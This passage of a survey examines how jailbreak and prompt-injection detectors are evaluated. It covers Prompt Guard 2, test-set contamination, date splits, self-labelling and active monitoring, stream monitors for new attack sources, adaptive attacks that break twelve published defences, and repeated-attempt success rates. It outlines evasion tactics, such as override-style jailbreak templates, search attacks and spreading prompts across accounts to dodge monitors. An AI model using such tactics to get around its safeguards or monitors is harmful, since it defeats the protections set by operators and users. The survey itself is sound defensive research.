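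Meta later tested Prompt Guard 2 on a private collection drawn from datasets it had not used for training, to measure how well the detectors handle new attack types and new benign text (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). The results for English prompts were as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.980 | 97.5% |
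| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught over four times as many attacks as the first version, despite a slightly lower AUROC. Its AUROC was only 0.98, so the few attacks it missed must have scored below a sizeable share of the benign prompts. These misses were far from borderline, as Biswas also found on other data.

The apparent conflict between these results and the outside tests makes sense given what Meta was trying to detect. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the first Prompt Guard was also meant to detect attempts to redirect a model to a new goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. They therefore limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and built the private test around the same task.

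Most of Biswas's hijack instructions lack such wording, so Prompt Guard 2 was not designed to catch them. The high miss rates are therefore less surprising, but they matter just as much to someone who installs the detector to protect an email assistant. The detector's design may also help explain its uneven results on Fomin's 18 datasets.

Meta recommends a different tool, AlignmentCheck, for redirected goals. It uses a large language model to judge whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's request. Meta tested both tools on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office-type tasks with injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection, 7.5% with the larger Prompt Guard 2, and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck. Prompt Guard 2 hardly affected how often the agents completed their tasks, but AlignmentCheck lowered the completion rate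 from 47.7% to 43.1%.

All the attacks in this test used one style of injection, written to look like an important message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks.

A private test set keeps other developers from training on it, but outsiders can't check its labels, its benign prompts or how new its attacks are. Chennabasappa and colleagues left competing detectors out of this test because they had chosen the data to be unfamiliar specifically to Prompt Guard. The 97.5% result is good evidence that Prompt Guard 2 recognises explicit jailbreaks from new sources, but it can't support a comparison with ProtectAI's detector.

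### Public prompts and newly written ones

Public test sets can suffer from *contamination*, which occurs when a detector's training data include test prompts or close copies of them. The detector's score then partly measures memory. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of contamination by comparing ten guardrails' results on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their results on 145 newly written ones. These guardrails judge whether content is harmful, which is a different task from detecting injections.

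Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports large drops for most of the other guardrails too. But by Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would therefore be much more accurate on the public set, even if it caught the same share of old and new attacks.

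Young's published totals are detailed enough to separate out the results for the harmful prompts. The last two columns of the table give ranges because Young does not list the results for the ten new benign prompts separately.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
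| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point loss in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one. But the three most accurate guardrails missed a far larger share of the harmful prompts in the new set. For Qwen3Guard-8B, that share was between 53 and 62 points higher than in the public set.

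Contamination could explain this, since other developers could have trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also seem harder. Many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful, while Young's often present a request as research or ordinary business. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider a reasonable question. A guardrail that defines harm differently could let it through, whether or not the guardrail had memorised the public prompts.

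Young recognises that the experiment can't prove contamination. The same uncertainty applies to Biswas's low miss rates for jailbreaks, because that jailbreak collection is also public. Biswas found no near-duplicates among three of the study's other test sources, but this doesn't show whether ProtectAI or Meta had trained on any of them.

A fairer experiment would use a new version of each public prompt, with the same kind of request and equally direct framing. A guardrail that flagged the originals but missed the new versions would probably have memorised the originals or learned their wording. If it flagged both, the losses in Young's study would more likely come from the subtler framing of its new prompts.

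## Jailbreaks that appear after training

Testing a detector on attacks newer than its training data avoids much of the doubt about contamination that affects public prompt collections, because the detector can't have trained on those attacks. In the main study of this kind, a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks from early 2023 still caught about 95% of those in circulation at the end of the year, and weekly retraining raised that to almost 100%. But the retrained detector caught only about a tenth of the prompts from two automated methods that were missing from the data.

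### Splitting by date

Suppose a collection covers jailbreaks from January to December. In five-fold cross-validation, the detector that scores a prompt from March has trained on about 80% of the prompts from April to December, including some that use templates that didn't exist in March. Arp and colleagues call this *temporal snooping* and describe it as a common pitfall. A split by date prevents it by requiring every training example to be older than every test example.

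Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much the rule matters for Android malware detectors. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, two published detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 in ten-fold cross-validation. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Part of the loss may come from the smaller training set, since the ten-fold detectors learned from nine tenths of all three years' data. In another test, the detectors scored 0.76 and 0.49 on malware older than their training data, so old malware was evidently easier to recognise than new malware.

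The date split also changed the ranking. In cross-validation, a neural network scored about as well as the better of the two detectors. Over the two test years, the neural network had the higher average F1, at 0.64 against 0.58, although the other detector was ahead for the first few months. The best choice therefore depends on how often the owner can retrain the detector.

Pendlebury and colleagues add the rule that benign and malicious examples should come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell the periods apart, for instance from functions that only newer versions of Android offer. Prompts have the same problem, because a benign conversation from 2025 may mention products and events too recent to appear in a jailbreak from 2023.

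*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) satisfies this rule by design. It collects 32,187 web pages with prompt injections that a browsing agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, records the date of each, and pairs it with a clean copy of the same page. However, a page entered the collection only if a classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns, and language models then confirmed the injection. Attacks that none of these tools recognise are missing, so even a test on the latest months would probably be too easy.

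A date split measures an error between $R_{\text{same}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$, the errors on known and new attack families. Old attacks stay in use, so the test period contains known and new families in whatever proportions attackers used them. This mixture is right for predicting next month's performance, but a small loss can mean either that the detector recognises new attacks or that few new attacks appeared.

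### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The other 3,000 simulate what attackers probably used. They use templates from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for jailbreak templates that worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from archived copies of the site and drew ten templates for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, as a novice might, and half favoured templates whose votes were rising fastest. A template could not appear before the day its vote count peaked. The researchers then combined each template with a harmful request, and nearly every request was different.

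Piet and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-3B on data from the first month and tested it on data from the next nine. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Over the whole test period, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks at that FPR and 2.0% at an FPR of 1%. Meta's first Prompt Guard missed 13.1% at an FPR of 1%.

The rise is large in relative terms, but a loss of about five points is small compared with many of those on left-out datasets. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference. The 3,000 simulated prompts use only 74 templates, each about 40 times on average, and popular templates stayed in use for months. Piet and colleagues also limited the collection to human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with almost any request. These templates have a lot in common, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions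 and play an unrestricted character.

Pretraining may also have exposed the detector to some of the "future" templates, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024. The results at an FPR of 0.1% are imprecise because each month has only about 2,000 benign prompts, so that rate corresponds to about two false alarms. The study is good evidence that popular handwritten jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, but weaker evidence that the detector could recognise a new method.

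### Retraining on the detector's own labels

When jailbreaks change slowly, a detector can be retrained with little human labeling. People label the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labels the new prompts, and a new detector trains on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct.

Suppose attackers use a modified template 100 times in a week and the detector flags 95 of the prompts. The next detector trains on these labels, 95 of them correct and five wrong, so it will probably recognise the template better and handle the next small change. If the detector had flagged only 10 of the prompts, the other 90 would have entered the training data as benign, and retraining would have made the detector more likely to miss the template.

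A detector trained on a month of human labels and then retrained weekly on its own labels did as well as one retrained weekly with human labels for every prompt. Both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. The next table shows Piet and colleagues' results at an FPR of 1% under different conditions.

| Human-labelled data | Retraining | Model | TPR, never retrained | TPR, own labels | TPR, human labels |
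|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | weekly | Llama-3.2-3B | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | weekly | Llama-3.2-3B | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | monthly | Llama-3.2-3B | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week | every two months | Llama-3.2-3B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month | weekly | TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month | weekly | Llama, final classifier only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

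Retraining on human labels gave nearly the same result every time, while retraining on the detector's own labels did worse than no retraining in four of the six rows. The problem is therefore the quality of the labels, not retraining itself. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a percentage point may be noise. The comparison also depends on the operating point. At an FPR of 0.3%, with one week of initial data and weekly retraining, using the detector's own labels raised the TPR from 95.5% to 97.3%.

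Retraining on only the prompts the detector was least certain about, to save computation, didn't work either. With the least certain half of the data, the TPR was 97.8% at an FPR of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector that was never retrained. With the least certain tenth, it was 96.8%.

### Judging a prompt by its effects

Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak, so they added *active monitoring*, which needs no labelled jailbreaks for training. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak, however it is worded, makes a model answer many kinds of harmful request.

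The monitor first checks whether the model's response to a prompt was harmful, and stops if it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini then separates the jailbreak template from the request inside it. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each from a different category of harm, and gives the resulting prompts to the open model Mistral-7B. If the responses contain at least five different categories of harm, the original prompt counts as a jailbreak. The monitor counts categories because a long prompt written for one purpose may produce the same harmful answer whatever request is inserted.

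At an FPR of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. The gap is partly deliberate, since a failed attempt does little damage. But the monitor also missed some strong jailbreaks because they happened to carry a mild request the first time. Piet and colleagues argue that a later use of the same template would expose it, which is plausible for popular templates but less so for one that an attacker uses once. The monitor runs only after the model has responded, so it can't block the first harmful answer unless the operator holds each response until the check finishes.

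This method's advantage appeared on attacks from outside the collection. Piet and colleagues generated 1,600 prompts with AutoDAN and 1,200 with GCG, and about three quarters of them produced harmful responses. The table shows the share each method caught.

| Attack | Retrained detector, all prompts | Active monitoring, all prompts | Retrained detector, harmful responses | Active monitoring, harmful responses |
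|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% | 14% | 79% |

The detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks under a date split missed about nine out of ten prompts here. If attackers had switched to these methods, self-labelling would have added most of their prompts to the training data as benign. Active monitoring did much better but still missed a fifth of the successful GCG attacks and about half of the successful AutoDAN attacks. Piet and colleagues attribute these misses to the separation step, which has trouble finding the template when part of the prompt is nonsense.

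On the main collection, active monitoring caught about 43% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed. Using its verdicts to automatically correct the detector's raised the TPR only from 99.8% to 99.9%, because the detector had missed so few jailbreaks. Active monitoring is probably more useful for finding examples of a new jailbreak method for people to label.

### A guardrail retrained six times

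*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor retrained six times between April and June 2026. Each round began after staff had confirmed a new threat that got past the current version and had supplied at least 30 examples of it. Language models then generated about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts of the same kind, and Sangfor trained a new version on a selection of them, along with the data from earlier rounds.

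The table gives the F1 score on each threat for the original version, the last version before the threat entered training, and the first version after it.

| Threat | Original version | Last version before | First version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
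| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

Training on a threat raised F1 on that threat by 11 to 74 points. Five of the threats came after earlier rounds of training on other threats, and those rounds had raised F1 by an average of only 7 points. Retraining therefore quickly improved detection of the threat it covered but did little to prepare the guardrail for the next one. Sangfor selected threats that had already defeated the guardrail, so the low scores before training don't show how well it would detect an average new attack. Three of the six threats are also new kinds of harmful content, not new jailbreak methods.

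The improvement did extend to other versions of the same method. Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail on LogicBreak, a published attack that also hides requests in symbols but was not in the training data. F1 rose from 77.3% to 92.4% in the round that covered symbols. However, F1 alone doesn't show whether a detector's errors are missed attacks or false alarms. The original version flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play prompts and still had an F1 of 84.1% on role-play.

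A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. Rounds succeeded for 14 of 15 threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the training data harder to poison.

Automatic discovery would save more time but can miss threats entirely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that updates itself after flagging prompts that look different from its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail on the two kinds of misinformation, the prompts looked so ordinary that it never updated.

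### Testing a stream against the known sources

Operators need a way to detect new attacks. Qian and colleagues try to do this from a stream of attack prompts, without deciding whether each prompt is harmful. They define a *source* as an attack method used against a particular model, and ask whether any known source could have produced the recent prompts.

Their monitor reads the target model's hidden activations for each prompt and reduces them to at most 32 numbers. For every known source $k$, it measures the distance $S_k(x)$ between a new prompt $x$ and the source's average prompt, taking into account how widely the source's prompts vary in each direction. It then compares this distance with those of $n_k$ calibration prompts $x_{k,i}$ that it set aside from the same source:

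$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,S_k(x_{k,i})\ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k+1}$$

This is a *conformal p-value*. Suppose a source has 99 calibration prompts, and four of them are at least as far from the source's average as the new prompt is. The p-value is then $(1+4)/100=0.05$. If the calibration prompts and the new prompt are independent draws from the same source, a p-value of 0.05 or lower occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

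For each p-value, the monitor computes $-\ln p_k(x)$ as evidence against the source. This averages about 1 for prompts that come from the source. The next table shows a hypothetical example with two known sources, GCG and PAIR, in which all the prompts in a stream have the same p-values.

| Stream | p-value for GCG | p-value for PAIR | Evidence against GCG | Evidence against PAIR | Smaller of the two |
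|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GCG | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| From PAIR | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| From a new source | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All three streams give strong evidence against at least one source, so a monitor using the largest value would raise an alarm for all three. The smallest value is high only if no known source fits. With the threshold of 2.56 from the main experiment, a monitor using the smallest value would flag only the new source.

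One unusual prompt proves little, so the monitor, called Persist-3, averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts before taking the minimum:

$$C_t=\min_k\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\ln p_k(x_r)$$

It raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches the threshold three times in a row. Each decision therefore depends on the last 12 prompts. Requiring three crossings removes many chance alarms, which allows a lower threshold. In a test on short streams, this raised the share of new sources detected from 37.6% to 46.6%.

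Averaging first means a single source has to fit the whole window. A stream that has just switched from GCG to PAIR may briefly fit neither, which can cause a false alarm. Of 10,640 short streams that switched between known sources, 507 triggered an alarm after the switch, and the first alarm always came within 11 prompts.

### How often the monitors found a new source

Qian and colleagues tested the method in 330 configurations, which combined eleven attack methods, four target models, two sets of harmful requests and five random seeds. In each configuration they left out one source and calibrated the monitor on the others. Every stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the left-out source at prompt 501.

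Persist-3 detected the new source in 45.8% of the streams. A second monitor, SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last 12 prompts, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each did so in less than 1% of the streams that switched between known sources. The 95% intervals for detection are wide (33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW) because there were only eleven attack methods to leave out.

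These detection rates are low, given that the streams contained 500 prompts from the new source. Waiting longer would probably not help Persist-3 much, because some new sources produce activations close to those of a known one. Across the eleven methods, the average evidence against the nearest known source had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. A high correlation is almost guaranteed, since the monitor uses the same evidence to decide. The average evidence explains the misses, but an operator can't calculate it for an attack that hasn't appeared yet.

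A missed source may matter less if a detector trained on the nearest known source also catches the new attacks. Qian and colleagues don't test this, and similar activations don't guarantee it.

SR-DKW has a higher detection rate, but its false-alarm rate also rises more as streams get longer. In a further test with fixed thresholds, its false-alarm rate on streams from one known source rose from 0% after 40 prompts to 14.8% after 1,000, while Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1.0%. An operator who doesn't know how long a stream will last would struggle to choose a threshold for SR-DKW.

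### Adding a monitor to an existing detector

Qian and colleagues also combined the monitors with MTK, which tracks a prompt through a model's layers, and with Prompt Guard 2. Once a monitor raised an alarm, every later prompt in the stream went to a stricter review. They replayed stored attacks on Llama-2-7B in 50 configurations, with 40 prompts from a known source followed by 40 from a new one. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination blocked or escalated.

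| Detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7.0 to 10.0 points hold only if the review stops every harmful response. They also required the monitors to escalate another 8% to 16% of all prompts in these streams, and only 5.3% to 7.7% of those additional prompts were successful attacks.

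That is not clearly better than chance. Of the 29,200 prompts in the streams, 1,729 (5.9%) were successful attacks, so escalating prompts at random would have found successful attacks at a similar rate. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that any extra escalation can only increase the number of blocked attacks, and that they did not compare their monitors with another trigger that raised the same number of alarms. Without that comparison, the gains don't show that recognising new sources is a good way to choose what to review.

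The monitor would be even harder to use on real traffic, because the streams in these experiments contain only attack prompts. Ordinary conversations, like new attacks, probably don't resemble any known attack source, so the monitor could flag them as a new one. An operator could run the monitor only on prompts that a detector scores as suspicious, but this would exclude the attacks that the detector misses completely.

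The monitor also needs several prompts from the same attacker. When new attacks alternated with known ones every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during 45% of the segments with new attacks. When they alternated every three prompts, it raised an alarm during only 8% of those segments, although 61% of the streams still triggered an alarm during at least one of them. On a service with many users, the operator would have to keep a separate stream of prompts for each account. An attacker who sends only a few prompts from each account would leave too few in each stream for the monitor to detect the attack.

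## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Splitting data by dataset, attack family or date gives test prompts that were chosen without regard to the detector, usually before it existed. An adaptive attacker first learns how the detector behaves, then looks for a prompt that gets past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks of this kind on twelve published defences, including four detectors, all of which were broken or badly weakened. Anthropic's classifiers have held up much better against paid attackers, but those attackers had a harder goal, and the first version tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

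### An average and a maximum

The error on new attack families, $R_{\text{new}}$, is an average over the families that attackers might use. An attacker who can choose needs only one attack that works. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of attack procedures that send at most $B$ prompts, where each prompt may depend on the replies to earlier ones. The attacker's best chance of achieving a harmful goal $d$ against detector $h$ is

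$$V_B(h,d)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B}\Pr\big[\text{at least one prompt from } a \text{ passes } h \text{ and achieves } d\big]$$

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's aim similarly, as the highest probability of a harmful response over all possible prompts. They count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the response is harmful. A prompt that passes the detector but that the model refuses therefore counts as a miss in $R_{\text{new}}$ but not as a success in $V_B$.

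Suppose a detector catches every prompt from nine new families and half of the prompts from a tenth. A leave-one-family-out test would give an average TPR of 95%. But an attacker who discovers the tenth family can use only prompts from that family, and has a 97% chance of getting at least one past the detector in five independent attempts.

Adding more families to the test makes the average more precise, but the maximum also covers prompts that nobody has written yet. LODO has the same limit because it changes the dataset but not the attacker. Testing can therefore show only that $V_B$ is at least as high as the value achieved by the best attack found so far. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the attacker was skilled and tried hard.

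### Repeated attempts

If a detector misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ attempts is $1-0.95^n$. This chance passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 64% at 20. If the detector misses only 1% of attacks, the chance is 18% at 20 attempts and passes 50% at 69.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each reply should do better than the formula predicts. But some goals are much harder to achieve than others, which has the opposite effect. If 5% of attacks always get through and the other 95% never do, repeating the same attack 20 times is no better than trying it once.

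Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models and varied the number of attempts allowed. Repeating the requests achieved little against GPT-4o, which complied with 7% of them within five attempts and 11% within 80. If every attempt had been independent and every request equally difficult, the share would have reached 69% within 80 attempts. Repetition worked much better against Vicuna, an older and weaker open model, where the share rose from 58% to 98%.

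Anthropic has reported prompt-injection results by number of attempts in its *system cards*, the reports that developers publish on tests of new models. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6 and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column gives the success rate expected if attempts were independent.

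| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

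The actual rate is lower in every row than it would be if attempts were independent, and the gap is largest for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. A gap would be expected if some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. In about a fifth of the computer-use scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. Still, a single-attempt rate greatly understates what a persistent attacker can do, by a factor of 13 for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts.

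These tests measure whole systems, not detectors alone. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate for computer use at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attack even without safeguards, so the setting can matter as much as the number of attempts.

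On the IPI benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but at 95% confidence, the same attackers could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the IPI benchmark.

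Not every developer publishes such figures. VentureBeat's comparison of system cards lists success rates at 100 and 200 attempts as unpublished for OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o1.

### One attack in many variants

An attacker can also vary the settings of a single method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine variants of PAIR and 36 variants of an attack that encodes requests. They used 100 harmful requests and small open models. For each attack they propose two measures besides the usual success rate:

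$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}},\qquad \text{UC}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}S(v)\big|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all requests, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of variants, and $S(v)$ is the subset of $\mathcal{P}$ on which variant $v$ succeeds. The *variant sensitivity measure* (VSM) is close to 0 when all variants work about equally well and close to 1 when one works far better than the rest. *Union coverage* (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

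| Attack and model | Mean variant | Best variant | Any variant (UC) | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The encoding attack on Mistral-7B could seem weak or very effective, depending on the variant tested. Even the best variant failed on 19 requests for which other variants worked. Detector tests have the same problem when they represent each attack family by prompts made with one setting. A detector could catch 90% of the prompts from each of ten variants and still miss one version of every request, if each variant got through on a different tenth of the requests.

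Union coverage compares 36 attempts with one, so some of the increase may come from repetition rather than variety. Running the best variant 36 times would show how much. Grading errors also accumulate across attempts. If the automatic grader wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as successes, 36 failures on the same request would produce at least one false success about 30% of the time. The true figure for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be well below 43%.

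VSM depends on which variants the researcher includes, because adding weak ones lowers the mean. For PAIR, the mean includes variants with only one or two rounds of rewriting, which are weaker than those with three.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

The variants in that study were fixed in advance, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers feedback from the defended system. They used four classes of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, in which people try to break the system by hand. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

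Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five rounds for each target, or 160 attempts.

Most of the papers that proposed these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a published rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks. Attackers using search raised this to 96%. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text, had rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks, but over 95% against search.

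Attacks developed with reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model itself to resist attacks. Data Sentinel is a detector that checks whether a text distracts a language model from a secret test task. Its developers had trained it against simulated adaptive attackers, and its published miss rate was near zero. Nasr and colleagues still got the protected model to perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

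MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. Attackers who searched for an attack that worked succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it. Most of the increase came from the search rather than from knowledge of MELON, so keeping the defence secret would have given only limited protection.

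In selecting the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not succeed against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit a narrower range of tasks, but without them the study does not show that every kind of defence fails.

### The four input detectors

The next table gives AgentDojo results for ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last column. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

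| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |

PIGuard resisted best, but it is also the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. It stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, yet attacks found by search succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed almost by half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their small gains in robustness if operators reduced false alarms to a practical level.

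Without a detector, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Testing with the fixed attack alone would therefore have made a detector seem unnecessary. PIGuard and Model Armor reduced the success rate of search, while Prompt Guard 2 did not. ProtectAI's 81% is not directly comparable because it excludes tasks that its detector made impossible for the attacker.

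The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which made the search easier. This is realistic for ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, because anyone can download and run them privately. It is less realistic for Model Armor, a proprietary service whose operator can withhold the scores from users.

### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

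This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counts as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A single run of the search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, but a large group found attacks that it missed.

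In the competition, there was no sign that either of the two detectors tested individually made attacks less likely to work. Participants attacked one task with and without ProtectAI's detector and another with and without Prompt Guard 2, each on six models. The share of successful submissions was higher with the detector in nine of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and slightly lower in one. Detectors are unlikely to help attackers, so participants may have reused prompts that had already worked without the detector. Even so, a strong defence should have stopped most of those prompts.

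### Classifiers built under sustained attack

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its classifiers and used what they found to improve the next version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which screens both the user's prompts and the model's responses. The system was trained on synthetic examples based on a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and on versions of those examples altered by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak methods.

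They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain. The test had ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

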